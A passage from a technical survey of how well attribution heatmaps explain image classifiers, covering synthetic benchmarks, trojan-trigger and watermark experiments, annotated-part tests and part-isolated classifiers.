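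The third place now contributes $+0.95$ and the other four contribute $-0.05$ each, for a total of $+0.75$. In the original image, only the third place is past the threshold, so the gradient marks only that place. Shah and colleagues conjecture that, in one special case, adversarial training leads to a classifier of this form. They haven't proved it, but in their experiments on the ten-number data, the gradients of adversarially trained networks marked only the place that held the signal.

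In photographs, leakage could affect large areas. If zebras stand on the left in some images and on the right in others, a gradient map could highlight empty grass on the right because stripes there would have raised the score. The map would be accurate about the network, but Shah and colleagues warn that readers can easily conclude from such a map that what is in the highlighted area influenced the prediction.

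### XAI-TRIS: shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted shapes like Tetris pieces in images of 64 by 64 pixels and compared 16 attribution methods on four tasks:

- In the linear task, either a T appears near the top left corner or an L near the bottom right, and the shape is the class.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and places, but multiplies the background by the shape instead of adding the shape to it.
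- In the rigid task, the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

The background was independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, or a greyscale photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so pixels just outside a shape become suppressors for those inside it.

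One score was the share of a map's total importance that fell on the planted shapes. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, Clark and colleagues counted both places where a shape could appear as correct in every image, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

No attribution method was best throughout. Most did worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise, as we would expect if they mark suppressors. In the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which finds edges without using the classifier, did better than nearly all the attribution methods.

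The design partly explains that result, because the networks needed very visible shapes to solve the rigid task, and an edge filter finds such shapes easily. Clark and colleagues accept that objects in real images usually stand out less. The test therefore shows that many methods did worse than an edge filter in conditions that suited the filter, but it does not show that the filter would beat them on photographs.

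The accuracy of the maps also depended on the network. In the rigid task with smoothed noise, an MLP was right 99.5% of the time and a CNN 100%, but the CNN's maps were much more accurate. Someone who compared the two networks only by how well they classify might not realise that their maps differ so much.

### Trojan triggers and a blank map

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) worked with photographs and a much larger network. They trained trojans into it, which are faults that make a network give the wrong label when an image contains a certain trigger. A smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a photograph made the network label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. To plant each patch trigger, they pasted a patch of 64 by 64 pixels into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. They also blurred the edges of the patches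 so that the network couldn't learn to react only to sharp borders.

Because the emoji reliably changes the label, a good heatmap should highlight it. Casper and colleagues ran 16 methods on images with patches and measured how well each heatmap correlated with the region the patch covered. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector.

The same researchers also scored the methods by the average distance between the heatmap $a$, with values from $-1$ to 1, and a mask $m$ that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere:

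$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - a_i|$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels. By this measure, most methods usually did better than the edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a map of all zeros. The exception was a simple method from Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper.

Most methods lose to a blank map because they spread their attribution widely, which does not mean that their maps fail to reveal the trigger. The patch covers about 8% of the image, so a blank map has an error of about 0.08. Each unit of positive attribution on the patch lowers the total error by one, and each unit elsewhere raises it by one. A map with no negative values therefore beats the blank map only if more than half of its attribution is on the patch. A map with 40% on the patch would still lose, even though that is five times the share expected by chance and would probably lead a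 person straight to the emoji.

The outline of the patch doesn't always include everything the network relies on, because some triggers work only in photographs of one class. One network learned to label a wallet with a green star as an "orangutan", but its training images also included other objects with stars, labelled correctly. The network therefore had to recognise both the wallet and the star, and a score based only on the star's outline would count a highlighted wallet as a mistake.

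### The watermark on the horse photographs

The best-known case of a heatmap exposing a confounder feature came about by accident rather than by experiment. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local edge patterns in a greyscale image and passes the summary to a linear model. The two recognised horses almost equally well.

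LRP produced very different heatmaps for the two classifiers. In one photograph of a horse and rider, it highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but mostly the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a photographer's watermark. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a similar one.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the watermark, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". These results are evidence, independent of the heatmap, that the classifier relied on the watermark.

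When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the watermark, the neural network's prediction and heatmap hardly changed. This is some evidence against the argument that LRP highlights any crisp, high-contrast shape, because the watermark was equally conspicuous in both cases but was marked only in the heatmap of the classifier that used it. However, they used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, which may explain some of the difference between the heatmaps.

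### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The horse study had no model for which the watermark was common but uninformative. In their 2026 experiments, Clark and colleagues supplied one. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the collection:

- In the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a pale, translucent logo with text near the top of the image.
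- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats have it, so the watermark carries no information about the class.
- In the third version, no image has it.

For each version, they trained small CNNs using five random splits of the images and five random sets of starting weights. The table shows the probability that a network scores a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, so guessing would give 0.5.

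| Training images | Class-linked test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The class-linked networks used the watermark. They had the best result in the table when it predicted the class and the worst when it didn't. The balanced networks did equally well with and without it.

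Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods to every network. These were Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, Deconvolution, which traces activity in the network back to the pixels, and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients to approximate Shapley values. For each map, they took absolute values and calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

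$$RIW = \frac{\text{average importance of a pixel in the watermark's area}}{\text{average importance of a pixel in the whole image}}$$

A value of 1 means the area is no more important than the rest of the image. If attribution follows class information, only the class-linked networks should give high values. If the methods mark suppressors, the balanced networks should too, since they may have learned to cancel out the watermark. If the methods react to anything new, only the networks trained without watermarks should give high values. If the methods react to how the image looks, all three kinds of network should.

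They were high for all three. The table shows the averages over watermarked cats and dogs.

| Method | Class-linked training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace edge filter, no network | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
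| Pixel values, no network | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Clark and colleagues put the values for the attribution methods at about 2. For the same photographs without the watermark, the averages were between 1.0 and 1.2. Low values are unexpected for the class-linked networks, because the watermark's absence from its usual place is evidence for "cat", just as its presence is evidence for "dog". The results were similar when the researchers put the watermark in random places.

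The watermark's presence explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variance in relative importance. Whether a network's training was class-linked or balanced explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the five methods can barely separate informative watermarks from uninformative ones.

The 3% figure understates the effect of training. Clark and colleagues calculated it over all the test images, including the half without watermarks, for which training made little difference. The watermark itself also accounts for so much of the variance that only a small share is left for anything else. For the watermarked images alone, the averages and standard errors in the paper imply that the type of training (class-linked or balanced) explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variance, depending on the method. Every method gave higher average values for the class-linked networks,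 and with LRP-αβ the excess over 1 was nearly 50% larger than for the balanced networks.

So the maps did contain some information about what the networks had learned. But a user normally has only one network, with no counterpart trained on balanced data to compare it with. A watermark looks highlighted at a value of 1.7 just as it does at 2.0, and the highest values came from networks that had never seen a watermark.

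A map that highlights the watermark may still be faithful to the balanced networks. Their score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had the watermark, so it affected their output even though it carried no information about the class. The networks may have used the watermark's pixels to suppress its effect. Clark and colleagues argue that suppression was not the main cause, because the balanced networks should then have given higher values than the networks trained without watermarks, and they gave lower ones. But the two kinds of network could have reacted to the watermark for different reasons. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that highlighted pixels need not carry class information than that the maps ignore the network.

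### Inverted colours

To find out which property of the watermark makes it receive high importance, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black instead of the reverse. The images still showed the same scenes with equally strong edges, and networks newly trained on the inverted values were about as accurate as before.

With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients also gave lower values for the class-linked and balanced networks but showed no visible change for the others. Deconvolution, LRP-αβ and the edge filter still gave the watermark extra importance.

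The formulas explain much of this. With the default baseline of zero, the multiplier $(x_i - x'_i)$ in Integrated Gradients is the pixel's value. Where the watermark is most opaque, it raises a pixel's brightness from 0.3 to 0.86, so the multiplier almost triples. In the inverted version, the same change takes the pixel from 0.7 to 0.14, and the multiplier falls to a fifth. The basic rule of LRP depends on pixel values in a similar way. Whether these methods treat the logo as important therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of 0 or 1 for white.

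This also complicates the claim in the paper's title, *Feature salience – not task-informativeness – drives machine learning model explanations*. The watermark is equally conspicuous to a viewer whichever numbers the computer stores, so inverting the numbers would have made no difference if visual salience were the cause. Pixel values explain the results better for Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and Clark and colleagues themselves conclude that raw intensity matters more than local contrast for most of the methods. Edges fit the results better for Deconvolution and LRP-αβ.

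Inverting the numbers for a zebra image would likewise make Integrated Gradients highlight the black stripes instead of the white ones, although the animal would look the same.

### Dark animals and bright vehicles

A watermark covers only part of an image, so Clark and colleagues also changed the lightness of whole images. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each as separate hue, lightness and saturation channels. In the class-linked version, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline version, all the images had the same distribution of lightness.

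The class-linked networks again depended on the shortcut. Their score was 0.97 on images of the same kind and 0.64 on balanced ones.

Darkness was as informative as brightness for these networks, because one indicated animals and the other vehicles. A method that tracks class information should therefore give the lightness channel more importance in both dark and bright images than in unaltered ones. Whichever version the network had trained on, four of the five methods instead gave the channel more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, so high values received high importance, as they had with the watermark.

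Deconvolution was the exception. It gave the lightness channel slightly more importance in both dark and bright images with class-linked networks, but showed no noticeable difference with balanced and baseline networks. Clark and colleagues note that a method that responds to class information should behave this way. But Deconvolution had not done so with the watermarks, so this result doesn't show that it reliably detects shortcuts.

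### Absolute values, other methods and larger networks

Clark and colleagues took absolute values before measuring importance, which may have removed the difference they were looking for. In a class-linked network, the watermark is evidence for "dog", so its pixels should mostly have positive scores in a map for "dog". In a balanced network that uses some watermark pixels to cancel others, positive and negative scores could sum to nearly zero. The absolute values would be large in both cases. The published figures don't show whether signed maps would have distinguished the two networks, but LRP scores have signs, and the heatmaps of the horse photographs included them.

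The relative importance also doesn't compare the watermark with the animal. The logo and text cover about 12% of the image, so a value of 2 means they receive about 24% of the total importance. The other 76% lies elsewhere, and some of it may be more concentrated on the cat's or dog's face than on the logo. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the animals may have received as much importance as the watermark or more. Depending on the cutoff, a thresholded map could highlight the watermark, the animal or both.

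None of the five methods was a CAM or occlusion method. Occlusion seems the most likely to give a different result, because it measures how the output changes when the watermark is covered. Covering the watermark should make "dog" less likely for a class-linked network but make little difference on average for a balanced one. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar when they removed the watermark from the horse photographs. But this prediction needs a test, because the leakage in BlockMNIST shows that occlusion can mark uninformative places too.

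The watermark networks were also small, with three convolutional layers each, and were trained on 6,720 images. The neural network in the horse study had been pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The horse study applied LRP-αβ to that network with the same settings as the 2026 study, and the heatmap did not respond to the horse watermark. In the 2026 study, LRP-αβ highlighted the watermark for every kind of network. The difference could come from the network, its training or the watermark itself, which was larger and more prominent in the 2026 images. Clark and colleagues tested one design per task and leave a comparison of designs to future work.

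Planted content that stands out can also make a method look better than it is. Clark and colleagues point out that lesions in brain scans and cancer cells on microscope slides often differ visibly from the tissue around them. A method that only follows pixel values or edges could find them and appear to have explained the network. They recommend benchmarks in which the informative content blends into the background.

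A heatmap could also highlight a zebra's stripes because they are among the brightest and sharpest things in the photograph, even if the network recognised zebras by the savannah behind them. To test whether the network relies on the stripes, a researcher could paint over them, or paint stripes on a horse, and see whether the label changes. The evidence in such a test comes from the label, but the heatmap can suggest what to edit. For example, nobody had noticed the watermarks in the horse photographs until an LRP heatmap highlighted one.

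## Comparing highlighted regions with annotated object parts

Researchers can compare a heatmap with named object parts in either photographs or computer-drawn scenes. Some have paid people to outline beaks, ears and wheels in thousands of real photographs. In a computer-drawn scene, a researcher can also delete an animal's tail and redraw the picture without it, whereas it is hard to remove a zebra's stripes from a photograph without leaving traces of the edit.

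If a heatmap is brightest on a bird's beak, three claims are easy to confuse:

- The highlighted region overlaps the beak. Anyone who has an outline of the beak can check this.
- The classifier needs the beak. To check this, someone has to change or remove the beak and see whether the output changes.
- The beak distinguishes the species. This depends on what beaks the other species have, not on the classifier.

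For example, a classifier may not need a distinctive beak if the tail is enough to settle the species.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species for *FunnyBirds*. Every bird has the same plain body, with one of 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 6 of wings, 4 of feet and 9 of tail, which makes 2,592 possible combinations. Each species is one of these combinations, chosen at random. The lighting, viewpoint and background objects vary at random. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

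Hesse and colleagues designed the species, so they know which parts distinguish one from another. On average, a species shares its eyes with about a third of the others but its tail with only about a ninth. A single part rarely identifies a species, but a combination of two or three often does.

Hesse and colleagues also removed parts at random from half of the training images, so the classifier was also trained on birds with missing parts, such as the beak. For these images, they accepted as correct any species that has all the remaining parts. Training on such images avoids the problem that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain their networks. With all five parts removed, the classifier did no better than chance, so the background contains no class information.

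A part's importance, $PI$, is the sum of the heatmap's attribution inside the part's outline, after the outline has been widened slightly. A part counts as marked if its share of the total attribution exceeds a threshold. Summing favours large parts, since even a uniform heatmap would give a wing more importance than an eye.

They then calculate three scores between 0 and 1. Completeness measures whether the map marks the right parts, and half of it comes from three checks. The first compares the marked parts with the smallest sets of parts that identify the species. If the tail and wings are enough and the map marks the tail and beak, it scores one half on this check. The second keeps only the marked parts, which should leave the prediction unchanged. The third removes only the marked parts, which should change the prediction. A map that marked every part would do well on all three checks,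 so the other half of the score is the share of unimportant parts that the map leaves unmarked.

Correctness measures whether the map gives the most importance to the parts that the classifier needs most:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho\big(PI(x_n),\; f(x_n) - f(x_n'')\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $f$ is the class score, and $x_n''$ is image $x_n$ with one part removed. The rank correlation $\rho$ compares the importance of the five parts with the drop in the score when each part is removed. A correctness of 0.5 means no correlation.

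Contrastivity measures whether the highlighted regions move when the map is made for a different species. The test uses pairs of species that each share different known parts with the pictured bird, and guessing scores 0.5.

The check against the smallest identifying sets is about parts that distinguish the species, while correctness is about parts that the classifier needs. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method, including these:

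| Method | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG16, an older CNN | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | Vision transformer | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| RISE, which hides random areas | Vision transformer | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| LRP adapted to transformers | Vision transformer | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
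| The network's own map | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| The network's own prototypes | ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Integrated Gradients mostly marked suitable parts on ResNet-50 but ranked their importance to the classifier poorly. Its correctness of 0.59 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. Even the highest correctness in the study, 0.79, corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. So a map can highlight parts that distinguish the species but poorly reflect how much the classifier relies on each one.

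Grad-CAM's results depended heavily on the network. On the vision transformer, its contrastivity was no better than guessing. Taking absolute values of Integrated Gradients slightly improved completeness on all three standard networks but lowered contrastivity, for example from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. We would expect this if negative scores help show which parts count against a species.

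BagNet had the best average across the three scores. It classifies patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and combines the results, so the evidence at one place in its map can't come from a distant part of the bird.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one part at a time is limited because it treats the classifier as if it used each part separately. If the tail and the wings are each enough to identify the species, removing either one may change little, although removing both would change the answer.

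### ConEx

A newer method builds its map from named parts and attributes. In *ConEx* (2026), Elisha, Barkan and colleagues start by having a language model list visual attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak". A segmentation program then looks for these in photographs, and ConEx discards attributes that it rarely finds. For each remaining attribute $k$, ConEx takes the classifier's average activation on image segments that show the attribute and subtracts the average on segments that show other attributes. The difference is a direction in the network's internal representation, which ConEx can look for at each position in a new image. The final map for class $c$ is

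$$\text{map}_c(x) = \sum_k \frac{p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus k)}{p_c(x)}\; M_k(x)\, R_k^c(x)$$

where $M_k$ shows how strongly attribute $k$ appears at each position and $R_k^c$ is the LRP relevance of the feature maps linked to it. The fraction is the relative fall in the class probability $p_c$ when ConEx blacks out the attribute's region. $M_k$ therefore locates the attribute, while the fraction measures how much the classifier needs it. Neither measures whether other classes have the attribute too, though ConEx asks the language model for attributes that set the class apart.

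On FunnyBirds with a ResNet-50, ConEx scored 0.78 for completeness, 0.64 for correctness and 0.92 for contrastivity, compared with 0.70, 0.56 and 0.68 for Grad-CAM. ConEx also beat four other methods on every score.

But Elisha and colleagues gave ConEx the five bird parts as its attributes, and these are exactly the parts the test scores. The other methods had no such information. The comparison also left out Integrated Gradients, which had higher completeness (0.86) and contrastivity (0.98) in the 2023 tests with a ResNet-50. The two sets of figures aren't perfectly comparable, since Grad-CAM's contrastivity was 0.78 in one and 0.68 in the other, but they don't clearly show that ConEx marks the right parts better than Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017. ConEx's advantage is in ranking the parts, and even there its correctness corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.28.

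### Outlines in real photographs

In FunnyBirds, a faithful map should mostly fall on the bird, because the background is useless by design. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that in ImageNet, which contains real photographs, some species may appear only in front of certain backgrounds, such as trees. A classifier may then use the trees, so the bird's outline isn't the right answer for a heatmap, and a map that matches it perfectly could be less faithful than one that doesn't.

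They also compared common measures of heatmap quality with the FunnyBirds scores. The widely used Average Drop, which measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when only the highlighted pixels are kept, correlated least with those scores. A map that highlights the whole image gets a perfect Average Drop. ROAD, the test that fills removed pixels from their neighbours, correlated much better, as did a new measure that combines ROAD with two others.

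In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) compared outlines of objects and their attributes with heatmaps and with direct tests of what networks rely on. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as bird, ship and truck. Paid workers outlined the main object in each photograph and recorded which of 18 attributes it has, such as a beak, wheels, a mane or floppy ears. They also outlined each attribute, but attributes of the whole object, such as "patterned", use the object's outline.

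Moayeri and colleagues trained a new final layer for each of about twenty pretrained networks. Every network classified more than 90% of the test images correctly. For each network, they kept the part of the Grad-CAM map above half its maximum and measured its overlap with the object as the area both cover divided by the area either covers. The average overlap was similar across kinds of network.

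They then added random noise to either the object or the background and measured the accuracy in each case, $a_{fg}$ and $a_{bg}$. If a network relies mainly on the object, noise on the object should do more damage. They call their measure relative foreground sensitivity:

$$RFS = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_{fg} + a_{bg}}{2}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a network with the same average accuracy under noise. If noise on the object reduces accuracy to 60% and noise on the background reduces it to 80%, the average is 70% and the largest possible gap is 60 points, so RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. A negative value means that the background matters more.

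This measure varied a lot between networks whose heatmaps overlapped the object to a similar degree. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values, although their heatmaps aligned well with the objects. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues painted the background grey. Noise of the same strength disturbs a large region more than a small one, but the trends were nearly the same when the researchers equalised the total amount of noise.

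Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training makes gradient maps better evidence of the class. This is consistent with the classifier relying more on the background, since backgrounds can also carry information about the class.

The object class also mattered. For ships and birds, many networks were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the object. Moayeri and colleagues sorted the images by how poorly the Grad-CAM maps aligned with the object, and found that the maps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and bird feeders for birds. Individual maps could therefore show plausible background shortcuts, even though the average overlap poorly indicated how much each network relied on the background.

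Elisha and colleagues also measured overlap with object outlines on a set of ImageNet photographs. With a ResNet-50, ConEx scored 0.76 and Grad-CAM 0.58. They caution that good overlap doesn't guarantee a better explanation. ConEx builds its attributes from segments of the object, which probably helps it match the outline regardless of what the classifier uses.

### Parts that are informative but not needed

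The attributes in RIVAL10 distinguish the classes. A linear classifier given only the list of 18 attributes, without the photograph, was right 93.3% of the time. But when Moayeri and colleagues painted over one attribute in the photographs with grey, most networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. ResNets trained to match images with captions lost the most, about 3.5 points on average. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that attributes people consider informative are not very important to deep classifiers.

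Another explanation is that the networks had plenty of other cues. The ten classes are very different, so a goldfinch without a beak is still easy to tell from a truck. A grey patch in the shape of a wheel also shows where the wheel was. The experiment therefore shows that these networks rarely need any one part, but they may still use parts.

Whether a part is distinctive also depends on how the dataset defines its classes. RIVAL10 groups zebras and sorrel horses into one class, "equine". Stripes can help a network tell equines from deer, but the network never has to tell zebras from horses.

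Moayeri and colleagues also looked for single units inside an adversarially trained ResNet that seemed to respond to an attribute. Grad-CAM can map the activation of any unit, as well as a class score. To find a unit for floppy ears, they took the ten dog photographs that activated each unit most and chose the unit whose maps best matched the ears. On new photographs of dogs, that unit's maps usually overlapped the ears well.

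They then repeated the search without limiting it to one class. The maps of the chosen units still looked reasonable, but the units' activations didn't separate images with the attribute from images without it. So a unit whose map falls on an attribute doesn't necessarily detect that attribute.

### Evidence stored at the beak but taken from the wing

More generally, a highlight on the beak may reflect evidence from elsewhere in the image. CAM methods score each position in a late layer of the network, where the features at one position have been computed from a large area of the image. In a vision transformer, attention lets every patch receive information from every other patch. The features at the beak's position may therefore describe the wing as well, and a high score there could be due to the wing.

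Methods that edit pixels don't have this problem. If covering the beak lowers the class score, the beak's pixels made a difference.

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) call this mixing "intra-object leakage", meaning that the internal representation of one object part carries information about other parts. They measured it mainly on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and about 200,000 photographs of faces. Both collections have labels for attributes of particular parts, such as a bird's wing colour or whether a person is smiling.

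The procedure for birds was as follows:

1. Use an automatic method to divide each bird into regions, and match the regions to annotated parts such as the head and wings.
2. Extract features for each region with a pretrained network.
3. For each region, train a linear classifier to predict the attributes of all the parts from that region's features alone.
4. Compare how well the matching and non-matching regions predict the attributes of a given part.

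Aniraj and colleagues call the result part specificity. For part $g$, it is the average score of the matching regions minus the average score of all the others:

$$PS_g = \overline{mAP}_g(\text{matching regions}) - \overline{mAP}_g(\text{other regions})$$

Mean average precision, $mAP$, measures how reliably a classifier ranks images with an attribute above images without it. The bar stands for an average over regions. If wing features predicted head attributes as well as head features do, part specificity for the head would be zero.

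However, a low value may not be due to the network. Many birds have heads and wings of the same colour, so the wing's pixels alone can predict the colour of the head. To separate real correlations from leakage, Aniraj and colleagues extracted the features in two ways. In late masking, the network processes the whole photograph, and the researchers then average the features located inside one region. In early masking, they block all attention between regions from the first layer onwards, so the features can depend only on that region's pixels.

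The table gives part specificity in percentage points for three generations of the DINO vision transformer.

| Network | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 26.0 |
| DINOv2 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| DINOv3 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 26.6 |

With late masking, the wrong part of a bird predicted an attribute almost as well as the right part. For DINOv3, the gap was only 1.9 points. The newest network had the smallest gap on birds, so the problem persists in newer models.

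Even with early masking, the correct part of a bird had an advantage of only 5.6 to 7 points over the wrong part, so much of the wrong part's success on birds comes from real correlations between parts. The faces give much clearer evidence of leakage, because wearing a hat is only weakly related to smiling. There, early masking increased the gap between the correct and wrong parts from about 2 or 3 points to about 26.

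The features from late and early masking differ in more than leakage. Late masking averages the features of the patches in a region, while early masking uses a separate summary token that can attend only to those patches. This extra difference seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for faces.

The experiment also shows only what the features contain. A classifier that gives weight to the features at the beak may or may not use the information about the wing stored there. We can't tell which from a heatmap, because it shows only where the features are.

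### Chest X-rays

The same disease can appear in different places on different X-rays, whereas a bird's beak colour is always on its beak. For X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues therefore use a measure called most-predictive-part overlap. For each X-ray that shows a condition, they find the region whose features give the highest score for that condition. The measure is the share of these X-rays in which that region overlaps the area that radiologists outlined.

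For RAD-DINO, a version of DINO trained on chest X-rays, the average over ten labels was 0.53 with late masking and 0.62 with early masking. For DINOv3, the averages were 0.49 and 0.57. So with late masking, the region that gave RAD-DINO's strongest evidence didn't touch the outlined area in nearly half of the cases.

This test is lenient because a region counts as a success if it touches the outline at a single point, which large regions do more easily. Some averages are also based on few images. The largest improvement for RAD-DINO was for collapsed lung, from 0.40 to 0.90, but every figure for that condition is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests there were only about ten cases.

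### Processing each part alone

Aniraj and colleagues propose a two-stage classifier. The first stage divides the object into parts, and the second processes each part without access to the others. They train both stages together, so training the second can improve which pixels the first includes in each part. On X-rays, this raised the overlap for the most predictive part from 0.58 to 0.76.

The division into parts improved too. When information leaks, a model can mark a small patch and still rely on features that describe the whole object. When it can use only the pixels inside each part, the regions expand to cover more of the anatomy. A highlighted region in an ordinary model may therefore understate how much of the object contributed to the evidence.

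Isolating the parts made the model less accurate and slower. When only the second stage made predictions, mean average precision fell from 72.0 to 63.5 for face attributes, but only from 34.7 to 34.2 for birds. The two-stage model processed 143 images per second instead of 310. Adding the first stage's predictions to the second's more than recovered the lost accuracy, but the first stage has access to leaked information, so the combined prediction no longer comes only from isolated parts.

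Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested classifiers whose predictions are explained through parts. Many of these classifiers compare image regions with learned prototypes, so their explanations take the form "this looks like that". Tomczyk and colleagues gave the network each explained region by itself and measured its accuracy, first with the original weights and then after retraining the last layers.

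They also measured how much the evidence for a region depends on the rest of the image. Let $e_n(x)$ be the evidence that the classifier reports for region $n$, and let $x_n$ be the image with every other region replaced by the average colour:

$$\text{cross-part influence} = \frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_n) - e_n(x)|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}$$

If the evidence came only from the region itself, hiding the others would change nothing and the result would be zero. Finally, they removed each region in turn and calculated the rank correlation between the importance the classifier had assigned to each region and the actual effect of its removal on the output. The table shows results for the 200 bird species, where guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

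| Classifier | Original accuracy | Isolated | Isolated and retrained | Cross-part influence | Faithfulness (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 0.17 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 0.34 |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% (full attention) | – | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.94 |

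The collapse without retraining exaggerates the problem, because these networks had never received isolated regions. Retraining better shows how much class information the parts contain. PDiscoFormer recovered all but 3.7 points, so its parts were informative enough even though the original network had relied on leakage. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT recovered much less.

Another test removed a region's pixels and measured how much of its evidence remained. Excluding SOP and IsoPartFormer, the four part-based classifiers that kept the most evidence each kept more than 80% when the average colour replaced the region. PDiscoFormer kept 66%. A user of such a classifier could point to a highlighted beak as the reason for a decision, even though most of that evidence would remain with the beak blanked out.

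SOP is an exception, and it shows that keeping the evidence local doesn't by itself make an explanation faithful. It already processes groups of image features separately, so its cross-part influence was low, but the importance it reported for a group was almost unrelated to the effect of removing that group.

### How IsoPartFormer adds up its evidence

IsoPartFormer, the classifier that Tomczyk and colleagues propose, divides the object into up to six parts without using part annotations. A vision transformer processes each part alone and compares the result with a learned prototype of that part for every class. Some evidence may depend on two parts together, such as a pale head with dark wings, so the classifier also processes each pair of parts. The class score is the sum

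$$z_c = \sum_k z_c^{(k)} + \sum_{(u,v)} z_c^{(uv)}$$

where $z_c^{(k)}$ comes from part $k$ and $z_c^{(uv)}$ comes from the pair $u$ and $v$.

The cross-part influence is zero by design. The faithfulness of 0.94 is an experimental result, because a sum that is exact on paper could still fail to predict the effect of removing a part. A separate breakdown of the model's components gives 0.90, still far above the other classifiers. When Tomczyk and colleagues trained the same model with full attention, faithfulness fell to 0.31 and cross-part influence rose to 20.4%. Since the parts and the training method were the same, this is good evidence that attention between parts causes the problem.

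IsoPartFormer used a much larger network than the others in the table, but a smaller version of it still reached 90.7% accuracy with isolated parts. Across 11 image collections, the large version averaged 94.3%, compared with 93.7% for the best competitor with leakage. But on several collections of everyday objects, it did slightly worse than classifiers that could also use the background, which IsoPartFormer removes.

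The isolation is also not quite complete. The step that assigns pixels to parts uses features of the whole image, so a part's outline could carry information from elsewhere in the image. Rong and colleagues found that the positions of selected pixels can reveal the class in retraining tests, and the same could happen here. The classifier also weights each part by the share of the object it covers, which depends on the size of the other parts.

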